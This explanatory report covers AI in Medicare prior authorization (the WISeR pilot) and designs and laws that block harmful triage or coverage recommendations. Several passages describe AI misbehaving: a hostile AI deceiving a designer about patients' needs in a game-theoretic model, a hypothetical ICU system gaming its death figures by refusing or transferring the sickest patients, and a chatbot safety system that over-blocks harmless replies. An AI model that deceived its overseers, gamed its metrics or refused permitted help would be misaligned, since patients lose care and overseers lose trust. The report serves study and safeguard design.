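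KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* attributes the growth in spending on skin substitutes largely to rising prices, which prior authorization does not directly change. Alongside WISeR, CMS standardised payment rates for these products nationwide. That reform lowers spending without refusing any patient care, although it can't determine whether a particular patient needs the product. The incentive formula also works badly for skin substitutes, because at the 2024 average price, a 20% share would come to $4,240 for a single refusal.

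### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages of records in September. More followed in October, including CMS's letters to four of the six companies. The records cover roughly the first three months of reviews and the planning before them.

HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against the pilot, quotes CMS's own actuary as warning that the payment gave the companies "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

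The denial figures are high but incomplete. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports that Virtix approved 47% of the Washington requests it had decided by 30 March. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try, according to the same outlet's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. The total number of refusals is less certain. One version of EFF's September post says two companies refused over 20,000 requests in three months, while Financial Express, citing EFF, reports 5,944.

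These rates are far above the 7.7% of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024, but CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so a higher rate is expected. Doctors new to the process may also have left out documents. A comparison between companies would be more useful if they reviewed the same mix of services, since a company that refused twice as many injections as another would need to justify the difference.

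The delays are better documented. CMS expects a decision within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes what CMS told each company:

- Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some of them 23 days old.
- Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, CMS wrote on 27 February.
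- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters and showed "denial patterns that raise questions", according to CMS's letter of 17 March.
- Innovaccer's online portal was still not working on 5 February, a month after it should have opened. CMS demanded a corrective-action plan and threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed its start about a month after the others, and said the faults were technical and did not affect clinical reviews. The October release contains no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer. In June CMS ordered Virtix to submit a corrective-action plan of its own for missing its deadlines, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports.

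The payment formula does not explain most of these failures, because a company earns nothing from a request it has not answered. Before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, which would also earn it nothing. Zyter's missing letters and Innovaccer's broken portal look like technical errors from a rushed launch, which came six months after CMS announced the pilot. The formula may have contributed indirectly, because a company that pays for its own reviews saves money by hiring fewer reviewers. Only the letter to Virtix raises the kind of problem that the actuary predicted, and it does not establish that the denials were wrong.

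A delay can hurt a patient whatever caused it. Washington State's hospital association, whose members have money at stake, surveyed 16 hospitals in the state and found that procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington State whose back pain left him unable to walk. Virtix refused him a steroid injection after three weeks, and he waited another four for approval. Under the payment rules, Virtix should receive nothing for that refusal, but he still waited about seven weeks in total.

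### Why fewer procedures may not mean less waste

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first measurement of the pilot's effect in the medical journal *JAMA* on 26 October. They used more than 310 million patient records to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the listed services in each state each month (HealthDay, 2026).

Neprash and Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, using 2024 and 2025 as the period before the pilot and January to June 2026 as the period after it began. Their difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in other states from the change in the pilot states. If injections had fallen by 90 a month in a typical pilot state and risen by 20 elsewhere, the estimate would be a fall of 110. The method assumes that both groups of states would have changed by the same amount without the pilot.

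| Service | Change per month | Relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| Other services in the pilot | −56.3 | −19.5% |

Services that needed no approval showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. This result makes it less likely that patients in the six states were using less care of every kind. The nationwide change in skin-substitute payments shouldn't distort the comparison much, unless doctors in the pilot states depended more on those products.

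This is fairly convincing evidence that the pilot reduced use of these services, but it can't show whether patients are better or worse off, because an injection that would have let someone walk counts the same as one that would have done nothing. Neprash said they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

The count also doesn't record why an injection wasn't given. The company may have refused it, or the doctor may not have requested it, either because she knew the patient didn't qualify or because she wanted to avoid the paperwork. If injections fell as much in Ohio as elsewhere while Innovaccer was approving everything there, refusals can't have been the main cause.

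Some of the missing injections may only be late. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who has had an injection every three months for several years. When he arrived at his clinic in February, he learned that he now needed approval and had to return about a month later. If a patient like him waited an extra two weeks each time, he would have an injection every 3.5 months instead of every 3, which is 14% fewer a year. That would explain nearly the whole measured fall even if no requests were refused. Many patients don't have injections on a regular schedule, so delay probably explains less than this, but it could still explain a good part of the fall.

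To find out whether the lost care was needed, researchers would have to follow the patients who went without it. The ambulance evaluation checked hospital stays and deaths, but those measures would miss much of the harm here, because a person whose back hurts too much to walk may never go to hospital. Researchers would need to ask patients about pain and movement, or have independent doctors review a random sample of refused requests.

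### How much the AI contributes to denials

No one outside CMS and the companies yet knows what the software does when a request is refused. CMS says a clinician decides, and Cohere says its technology only automates approvals and is "never used to deny care." EFF says important questions about the systems remain, and it is suing to obtain any tests of their accuracy or bias.

Cohere's statement could be true and the software could still affect who is refused. Suppose the software never refuses a request, but approves those it rates at least 90% likely to meet Medicare's rules and passes the rest to a clinician. If the company raises that cut-off to 98%, more patients who qualify will need a decision from a clinician who works for a business that earns money only from refusals.

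The software would affect refusals more directly if it showed clinicians a recommendation to refuse before they read the file, because reviewers under time pressure may follow it. To measure this effect, CMS would need to know how many requests the software approves alone, what it shows clinicians about the others, and how often they disagree with it. CMS could also give reviewers some files without the software's output and compare the refusal rates. If reviewers refuse just as many requests without it, something else is causing the refusals, perhaps the way the company is paid, how it trains its reviewers, or the requests themselves.

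### Attempts to end or expand the pilot

GAO decided in May that CMS should have sent the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a bill in June to cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. Congress passed a stopgap spending law that keeps the pilot running and expires on 11 December 2026.

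CMS plans a "gold card" that would exempt doctors with a good record from full review. It has also said it may add companies, regions and services. In a June 2025 planning document, it considered adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, some of which would need urgent decisions. A seven-week wait like Edgerly's could be too long for a patient with cancer.

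## Rule-based blocks on harmful recommendations

In the WISeR pilot, a rule-based block requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal, however badly the request scores. The rule applies whatever caused the bad recommendation, so nobody first has to find out whether the cause was the AI's objective, a typing mistake or the way the company earns its money. But a block can also stop correct recommendations.

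### Constraints and penalties

Without a block, a triage model recommends the action that scores highest. A rule that blocks some actions is called a constraint, and the model then recommends the highest-scoring action the rule permits. A developer can also discourage an action with a penalty, which lowers its score but leaves it available.

In the life-year example, treating the 85-year-old scores −$15,000 and denying her treatment scores zero. If the developers subtract $20,000 from the score of any denial when treatment would raise the patient's chance of survival by at least 10 percentage points, denying her scores −$20,000 and the software recommends treatment. But if the price of the treatment then rises from $40,000 to $50,000, treating her scores −$25,000 and the software recommends denial again. A constraint that forbids the denial would block it regardless of the treatment's price.

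That is also the main argument against constraints. The treatment gives her one expected life-year, and a health system that could never refuse it would have to pay $5 million for that year if the manufacturer charged that much. Other patients would lose the care that the money could have bought.

Many blocks avoid this problem by forbidding only automatic denial, so the software can still send the case to a person. If a review costs $200, sending her case for review scores −$200 and treating her scores −$15,000, so the software selects review. The human reviewer may still refuse to treat her.

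Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) chose weighted connections over true-or-false rules for METHAD, an experimental adviser for hospital ethics cases, which they describe in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. METHAD combines facts such as the patient's capacity to consent and produces a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). The researchers decided against true-or-false rules because ethics discussions need finer distinctions, and because covering every interacting factor would take a very long list of convoluted rules.

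This is a good objection to writing all of medical ethics as rules, but a block needs to cover only a few outcomes that the hospital never wants software to produce on its own. METHAD is also weak evidence that weights would work for triage, because its pilot version left out justice, the principle most directly relevant to who gets scarce care.

### Four ways to build a block

Designers can hide an input from the model, forbid an action, require the model to catch a minimum share of emergencies, or let it approve care but never deny it.

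Removing the date of birth has little effect on the life-year score, but without the price, a treatment that adds any life would score above zero and the software would never recommend denial. The health system would also lose its only control over spending.

A rule can forbid an action directly, but it doesn't change the software's objective, so the software moves to the next-best action the rule allows. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* (Ueda, Walston and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system whose goal is to reduce deaths in intensive care. It could improve its figures by refusing the sickest patients or transferring them elsewhere. A rule against refusals would still allow transfers. Similarly, coverage software barred from denying a nursing-facility stay could still approve it three days at a time. Whoever writes the rule has to anticipate these substitutes.

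A rule for emergency triage can set a minimum sensitivity, which is the share of true emergencies that the model refers. A hospital might require 95%. Because the rule applies to all patients together, a model can meet it while missing many of the emergencies in a smaller group. Suppose 100 emergencies arrive, 90 in patients under 80 and 10 in older patients. A model that refers all 90 younger patients but only 5 of the older ones meets the 95% requirement.

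The hospital can set a separate minimum sensitivity for each age group, but then it needs enough cases to check each one. A model would have to catch 59 emergencies in a row before the hospital could be about 95% confident that its true sensitivity is above 95%. The rule also doesn't limit false alarms, since a model that refers everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. To meet the minimum, the hospital lowers the referral threshold until the model catches enough emergencies. The threshold implies how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily, a ratio that perhaps nobody chose. A threshold of 4%, for example, treats a missed emergency as 24 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

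A rule that lets software approve care but never deny it works best in coverage review. If the software approves too much, the payer loses money and some patients get treatment they don't need, but nobody loses care because of a score alone. The rule fails when treatment is scarce, because approving the last ventilator for one patient denies it to another. Emergency departments face a milder version of this problem, since software that may only raise a patient's urgency still pushes other patients back in the queue.

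### One rule applied to the invented patients

Suppose a health system adopts the rule "no automatic denial if the recorded survival gain is at least 0.10" and applies it to the patients from the earlier examples.

| Patient (invented example) | Recorded gain | Score | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, correct entries | 0.20 | +$110,000 | Treat | Treat |
| Aged 85, correct entries | 0.20 | −$15,000 | Deny | Send to a person |
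| Aged 45, price entered as $400,000 | 0.20 | −$250,000 | Deny | Send to a person |
| Aged 45, gain entered as 0.02 | 0.02 | −$25,000 | Deny | Deny |

The rule stops both the 85-year-old's denial and the one caused by the mistyped price, because it depends only on the action and one recorded fact about the patient. A reviewer should then notice the wrong price. The 85-year-old's file contains no mistake, so the reviewer has to decide whether the policy itself should apply to her.

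The rule does not protect the patient whose gain someone mistyped as 0.02, because it relies on the same wrong number as the score. If nearly everyone with this illness has a gain of about 0.20, a separate check could flag an entry of 0.02 before the software uses it. But that check would miss an error that affects a whole group. If a hospital has no estimate for patients over 85 and its software stores the blank as zero, the rule protects none of them.

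Someone also has to choose the 0.10 limit. A patient with five years left and a gain of 0.09 scores −$28,750, and the software denies her automatically, though a patient with a gain of 0.10 would get a review. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would protect both her and the patient with the mistyped gain. But human reviewers would then have to check almost every denial of a treatment that helps at all, and the health system would save little by using the software.

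Now suppose the health system has $40,000 left, enough for one treatment, and the 45-year-old and the 85-year-old both need it. Their entries are correct and each would gain 0.20, so the rule protects them equally and doesn't determine who gets the treatment. The health system could draw lots or treat whoever applied first. It could also use the life-year score, which would put the 45-year-old first and restore the ranking that the rule had blocked.

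### A filter based on wording

The survival-gain rule depends on a number that somebody can check. The AI Inversion Model, a theoretical safety filter that Cohen and colleagues published in May 2026, instead tests how closely a recommendation's text resembles descriptions of unethical conduct.

The filter first turns the recommendation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The filter then compares the embedding with two reference points, or poles. Cohen and colleagues call the negative pole "Absolute Evil". It represents extreme indifference to patients and is based partly on psychiatric descriptions of psychopathy. The positive pole, "Absolute Necessity", represents beneficial care and justified triage. Software is supposed to rebuild both poles every 24 hours from court rulings, health law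 and writing on medical ethics.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. Write *S*_good for the recommendation's similarity to the positive pole and *S*_bad for its similarity to the negative one. The filter then calculates

*P* = *S*_bad / (*S*_good + *S*_bad).

It approves the recommendation if *P* is below 0.45. If *P* is above 0.55, it rejects the recommendation, records the reason and calls in a person. A second test tracks how fast and in what direction the wording shifts as the system writes its recommendation, and treats a fast shift towards the negative pole as a sign of bad faith.

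In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI system tries to speed up surgery by skipping the final check that someone has consented for the patient. Cohen and colleagues give this proposal a similarity of 0.15 to the positive pole and 0.85 to the negative one, so

*P* = 0.85 / (0.15 + 0.85) = 0.85,

and the filter halts the preparations. Two other scenarios, a skipped check on a repaired blood vessel and a cheaper experimental implant used without specific consent, score 0.72 and 0.62.

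The values 0.45 and 0.55 illustrate the arithmetic. Cohen and colleagues describe them as placeholders and used no clinical data. Their scenarios are also easy cases. A rule such as "no surgery without recorded consent" would stop the first, and a hospital could check that rule without interpreting any text.

The filter gives no verdict when *P* is between 0.45 and 0.55, and hard cases seem likely to fall in that range. A letter denying treatment to the 85-year-old would mention her prospects, her suffering and the cost, so it might resemble both poles. If its similarity were 0.60 to the positive pole and 0.55 to the negative one, *P* would be 0.48, and the filter would neither approve nor reject it. *P* also depends only on the ratio of the two similarities, so the filter can reject text that resembles neither pole. For example, if an administrative note had similarities of 0.06 to the positive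 pole and 0.10 to the negative one, *P* would be 0.63, and the filter would reject it.

The more basic problem is that similar wording is not evidence of harm. "Further treatment is unlikely to help, and we recommend comfort care" may be kind and correct for one patient and a fatal mistake for another. The filter gives the sentence the same score in both cases because only the patients differ. A mistyped price would barely change the text of a denial, so the filter would probably miss the errors that the survival-gain rule stops. An insurer could also learn to phrase its refusals warmly. The test for bad faith is meant to catch such manipulation, but an honest doctor who argues forcefully for an unwelcome priority might also fail it.

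Cohen and colleagues admit several of these limits: a linear filter may flag too much, the source texts could carry old biases into the poles, and tragic choices under severe scarcity remain even with the filter. The poles are also rebuilt daily, and if they move, the same recommendation could pass one day and fail the next. That inconsistency would be undesirable in a safety rule and would make an appeal hard to argue. The log may be the most useful part of the proposal, since a reviewer could see which recommendations the filter stopped and how they had scored.

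### When a cap on harm withholds treatment

Statisticians can also build the constraint into how a model learns. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, look for the rule that produces the most good outcomes while harming no more than a fixed share of patients. They count a patient as harmed if the patient has a bad outcome with treatment but would have had a good one without it.

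Average results can hide this kind of harm. One of their examples compares a drug that helps 80% of patients and harms 20% with a drug that helps 60% and harms nobody. The net benefit is 60 percentage points for both drugs, so a model that maximises average benefit would rate them equally.

Doctors never see the same patient both with and without treatment, so nobody can count the people a treatment harmed. In the earlier invented example, treatment raises survival from 60% to 80%. It could do this by saving 20 patients in every 100 and harming none, or by saving 40 and killing 20 who would otherwise have lived. A developer who wants to cap harm therefore has to make an assumption about how many patients the treatment harms, and that assumption determines how many get care.

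| Assumption (invented example, 100 patients) | Harmed if all are treated | Treated under a 5% cap | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment harms nobody | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Each patient's two outcomes are unrelated | 12 | 41 | 68 |
| Worst case | 20 | 25 | 65 |

The most cautious assumption leads to 15 fewer survivors than treating everyone. Under all three assumptions, treatment saves more people than it kills, so the cap leads to more deaths overall even when the fear of harm is justified. Someone could still defend the cap by arguing that it is worse for a doctor to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, but that is a moral position the hospital would have to adopt openly.

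Wu and colleagues tested their methods on the records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, with survival beyond 30 days as the outcome. The treatment was right heart catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart to take measurements. A rule that only maximised survival would have given the procedure to 75% of patients. The two most cautious methods would have given it to 38–40% with harm capped at 5%, and to far fewer with a cap of 2%.

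The fall to about 40% may not be a loss. Doctors had given the procedure to 38% of these patients, and earlier research had raised the concern that it harmed many of them. The researchers estimate that choosing patients by the cautious rules would have led to more survivors and less harm than the doctors' choices did. Those estimates assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival.

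A cap on harm from treatment could lead to the same denials of care to older patients that a block on denial is meant to prevent. Under a cap, the first patients to lose treatment are those whose net benefit is smallest relative to the possible harm. These could include frail people, who often suffer more complications. The two kinds of rule can also conflict. Suppose a hospital forbids automatic denial when the survival gain is at least 0.10 and forbids automatic treatment when the possible harm is above 0.10. A patient whose survival would rise from 60% to 80% has a gain of 0.20 and a worst-case harm of 0.20, so the software may neither deny nor approve her treatment, and a person has to decide.

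Wu and colleagues also prove that their cap amounts to a penalty. The best capped rule treats a patient only if her chance of benefit is more than 1 + *β* times her chance of harm, where *β* is the number that keeps total harm at the limit. A stricter cap means a larger *β*. So constraints differ sharply from penalties only when they protect each patient separately. A cap on total harm still lets the software expose one patient to a high risk of harm if the expected benefit is large enough, just as a minimum sensitivity lets it miss some emergencies.

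### Choosing what the software may see

Developers usually hide an input such as race or age from an AI because they think using it would be unfair. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives a different reason, which is to limit the damage if the AI is working against its user. The paper presents a mathematical model and uses no patient data.

In the model, a designer knows what share of patients needs a treatment but not which patients need it. She reveals another attribute of the patients to an AI, which reports how that attribute relates to need. The AI is either completely helpful or completely hostile, and she can't tell which. She can check only that the report agrees with the totals she already knows. She gains 1 point for each patient she treats who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each she treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each she leaves untreated.

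Suppose the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the treatment is needed by everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. In the best case, the AI reports this and the designer treats exactly the right people. In the worst case, a hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. The designer knows that 40% of all patients need treatment, and the lie fits because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer therefore treats the whole larger group, where nobody needs it.

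| What the designer reveals (40% need treatment) | Best case, points per patient | Worst case, points per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute that singles out just under 20% | about +0.20 | about −0.20 |
| An attribute that singles out 40% | +0.40 | −0.60 |

An attribute that picks out a small group limits the damage, because the AI can mislead the designer only about that group. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% from the rest, a hostile AI can cause unnecessary treatment for at most 1%. It can't persuade her to treat the other 99%, because she knows most of them don't need it.

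Fudenberg and Liang find that when no more than a third of patients need treatment and the designer is moderately worried about the AI, the designer should reveal attributes that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never prove that she doesn't. Their model counts only unnecessary treatment as a harm, and gives 0 points for leaving a patient untreated even if she needed care. So the result, which looks like a mathematical argument for software that approves and never denies, doesn't by itself justify such software.

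The advice reverses if the actions are swapped, so that a health system treats patients by default and denial is the risky step. If the health system gains a point for each correct denial and loses one for each wrong denial, the same mathematics favours attributes that can prove a patient does not need care. A health system therefore has to decide which mistake it fears more before it can take a list of safe inputs from the model. Most of the harmful systems described so far also pursued a flawed goal without being hostile, and Fudenberg and Liang leave such partly misaligned systems to future work.

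### How often rules block the wrong thing

Insurers and hospitals seem to have published very little about how often blocks on triage software stop a recommendation, or how often those blocks are correct. The most detailed recent test is of a related problem, the safety of mental-health chatbots. For *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) worked with two trainee clinical psychologists, who settled on four rules for a chatbot's replies. One rule requires any reply to a person in crisis to include a crisis line, and another forbids the chatbot from giving a dose for a medicine it names.

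A language model reads each conversation and answers 15 questions about it, such as whether the person is in distress. A text search answers a sixteenth, whether the reply contains a US emergency or crisis number. Fixed rules then turn the 16 answers into a verdict. The team proved seven properties of the rules using a program that checks logical statements, and separately tested all 393,216 valid combinations of answers.

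The proofs did not prevent over-blocking. The team tested the system on 500 borderline prompts from a collection designed to reveal excessive caution. After the team revised the rules and the questions, the share of replies blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. Applying the new rules to the old answers changed only one of the 500 outcomes. Nearly all the increase came from rewording the questions, which made the language model answer "undetermined" more often. The system treated undetermined answers as the more dangerous possibility, so it blocked more replies.

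In a separate sample, the system blocked 22 of 50 harmless conversations. The same language model blocked only 4 when it judged replies directly by the same rules. However, it also called for adding a crisis number to 55 of the 65 replies that already contained one. The fixed system could not make this error because it searched the text for the number.

Lyu and colleagues consider the system unready for use because only 56 of the 500 borderline replies passed through unchanged. They traced most of the extra blocking to undetermined answers. Ignoring those answers would have reduced the blocked replies from 80 to 24, while sending every reply with an undetermined answer to a person would have meant 431 reviews. The two clinicians chose to keep the cautious setting after the team showed them its drawbacks, although nobody had evidence that it caught crises the alternatives would miss.

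Filters that learn from examples can also block too much, and a bare refusal is a poor response to someone asking about an overdose. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four of these filters on 1,100 dangerous medical questions. The filters prevented some unsafe answers, but they blocked erratically and often blocked safe advice too.

Hospitals have used rules in prescribing software for much longer. The software interrupts a doctor whose order matches a rule about allergies, interactions or doses. These rules guard against harmful treatment, and doctors can usually override them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The alerts can still be worth having. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug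 tolerance assertions* cites reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors, but warns that doctors who override by habit will overlook important alerts.

An override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out, so it does not prove that the rule was wrong or the doctor careless. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Their usual reasons were sensible, such as wanting to repeat the measurement or talk to the patient first.

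The volume of alerts leaves little time for such thought. On one large health system's inpatient wards, interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time, or less than five seconds each, according to figures cited in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with narrower rules, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

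Rules can also have technical errors. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help nurses identify suicidal inpatients. The alert went off when a diagnosis such as depression appeared anywhere on a patient's problem list, when it should have used the reason for admission.

Making a rule impossible to override would stop people ignoring it, but could also delay care. The systematic review of prescribing alerts describes one alert, close to a "hard stop", that caused clinically important delays in treatment. A block on denial could also cause delays if the patient gets nothing while her case waits for a person to review it. If an insurer is already paying for a nursing-facility stay, it can keep paying until the review is over, so a needless block costs only money. But if she needs approval before treatment can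 start, blocking the denial still leaves her untreated. The rule therefore also needs a deadline and a default, such as automatic approval if nobody has decided within 72 hours.

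## Legal limits on algorithmic denial and the human reviewers they depend on

A hospital or insurer can remove a block it chose to build into its software, but not one that a legislature or regulator has imposed. An outside authority can also punish it for ignoring an imposed block. Most of these rules apply to coverage review. Many require a clinician to decide any refusal, so they protect patients only if that clinician examines the case rather than simply signing what the software recommends.

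### The Medicare Advantage coverage rule

CMS issued this rule in April 2023, and it has applied to Medicare Advantage insurers since 1 January 2024. Its text was still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Insurers must use Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes to decide whether care is medically necessary. They may not refuse a basic Medicare benefit using criteria from outside Medicare's rules.

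If Medicare's criteria are incomplete, the insurer may write its own, but it must publish them and the evidence for them. If it adds criteria to interpret one of Medicare's general provisions, it must also show that the clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh the clinical harms, including harm from delayed care.

These requirements do not mention age, but they would probably stop the invented life-year score. Medicare's criteria put no dollar value on a life-year, and an insurer could hardly add one, because saving money is not a clinical benefit. If Medicare covers the 85-year-old's treatment, her insurer could not lawfully use her score of −$15,000 to refuse it.

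The regulation's text on medical necessity doesn't mention algorithms either. CMS explained how it applies to them in a February 2024 memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. An insurer may use software to assist with a decision, but it breaks the rule if it uses software that bases the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances.

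In the memo's example of post-acute care, an insurer may forecast how long a patient will stay, but it may not end her coverage on the forecast alone. It has to reassess her before it sends the notice ending coverage, and it can stop paying only if she no longer needs that level of care. In the earlier example of ten nursing-facility patients, the five who still needed care on day 17 would keep their coverage, as long as the reviewers assessed them correctly. CMS also says that AI may not shift the coverage criteria over time, because the published criteria are fixed. An insurer therefore could not let a model tighten its limit each year by learning from stays that the limit had shortened.

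The memo also restricts ways insurers can limit care without denying it outright. If a hospital patient qualifies for the type of facility her doctor has ordered, the insurer can't redirect her to a different setting. Approval for a course of treatment must also last as long as the treatment is medically necessary, which should make it harder for insurers to approve a stay three days at a time. But the memo doesn't limit how often an insurer may reassess a patient, so a forecast of a short stay could still lead to an early review.

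Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the decision. If a patient appeals the end of her post-acute care, the insurer must prove that ending it was correct.

CMS enforces the rule through audits, in which physicians re-examine denied requests. It expected its 2024 audits to cover insurers with about 88% of Medicare Advantage members. The agency can warn insurers, require corrective plans, fine them or stop them from enrolling new members.

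The rule came too late for Gene Lokken, whose coverage ended in July 2022. CMS later proposed further safeguards, including a ban on discriminating against members when using AI (Patil and Graham, *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*). In April 2025, it announced that it would not finalise its AI proposals (CMS, 2025). The 2024 rule still applies, but the explicit limits on algorithms are in a memo, which an agency can generally withdraw more easily than a regulation.

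### Age discrimination and decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Its implementing regulation, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), covers "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR 92.210), which it defines broadly enough to include a paper checklist as well as AI.

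The US health department (HHS) enforces the rule through its Office for Civil Rights. That office had learned of possible bias in states' plans for allocating scarce treatment during the pandemic, according to National Law Review. The rule also covers ordinary clinical care. Any provider that receives Medicare payments must comply (DLA Piper, 2024), as must insurers that receive federal assistance.

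A hospital or insurer must not discriminate through its use of patient care decision support tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Both duties took effect on 1 May 2025, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's guide, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025). If the Office for Civil Rights finds a violation and can't reach a voluntary settlement, it can begin the process of cutting off federal funds.

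A federal court struck down the regulation's gender-identity provisions in October 2025. HHS (2026) announced in June that the core protections remain in effect, and its Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that everything else in the rule does too.

The duty to look for risky tools has a weak point because it depends on their inputs. The care-management tool that predicted spending left out race but used age and sex, so a hospital would have to identify it and reduce the risk of discrimination from its use, arguably including discrimination by race. The search might miss a life-year score that estimates survival only from frailty and diagnoses. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital might have no reason to check the score.

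The regulation also forbids an insurer from refusing a claim because of age, but lets it refuse for a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason such as lack of medical necessity.

Section 1557's ban on age discrimination relies on the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which has broad exceptions. A federally funded programme may take age into account if that is reasonably necessary to its normal operation or to an objective set by statute. It may also use reasonable factors other than age, even if they disadvantage older people. Age limits set by other laws, such as Medicare's eligibility age of 65, are exempt.

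HHS regulations under the 1975 Act restrict the use of age as a stand-in for something else. A hospital that uses age to estimate how many years the 85-year-old has left would have to show that the programme needs to know this, that age is a reasonable guide to it, and that estimating it for each patient individually is impractical. A model that estimates her remaining years from her frailty and heart failure weakens the last argument. But the hospital could remove her age from the model and call frailty a reasonable factor other than age, if frailty is directly and substantially related to what the programme does. The hospital would then have a better legal defence, even though her score could stay at −$15,000.

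Protection against unintended racial bias has also weakened. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that HHS has stopped using disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin but not age. Disparate impact is the idea that a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. The change matters for a tool that leaves out race but still gives Black patients lower priority, because a case against its user would rest mainly on the tool's effects.

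### State laws on who may refuse care

California's SB 1120 is stricter about software than the federal rules. It applies to state-regulated health plans and health insurers, and Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* gives its start date as 1 January 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may still approve requests, so the law is a legal form of the approve-but-never-deny block.

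The law also bars software from basing its decisions solely on group data and from discriminating directly or indirectly, and it allows regulators to inspect the software. It further requires that a tool not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". No tool could meet that standard if regulators took it literally, because even a good one will sometimes contribute to a harmful mistake.

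SB 1120 also sets deadlines. A plan has five business days to decide an ordinary request once it has the information it needs, and 72 hours if waiting would endanger the patient. If it misses the deadline, it must explain the delay and may have to pay a penalty, but the request is not approved automatically. The plan can't stop care a patient is already receiving until the treating doctor has agreed on what will follow. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, both the Department of Managed Health Care and the Insurance Commissioner can impose penalties.

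Other states have adopted similar laws. Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers from using automated systems to make any part of a denial decision, but allows them to use these systems for administrative support. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, resembles California's. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally and use independent judgment. This requirement comes closer to describing a good review than one that asks only for a signature.

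Most of these laws do little for people over 65. Federal law generally overrides state rules on Medicare Advantage, except those on licensing and solvency, so California's ban on denials by software probably doesn't protect Californians in these plans. They have to rely on the federal requirement that a suitable professional review any denial.

### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the main law on this subject that explicitly covers emergency triage. It classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, along with software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers must manage risks, check data quality and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A hospital that uses one must assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority,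 who must be able to disregard or override its recommendations. National authorities will enforce these duties.

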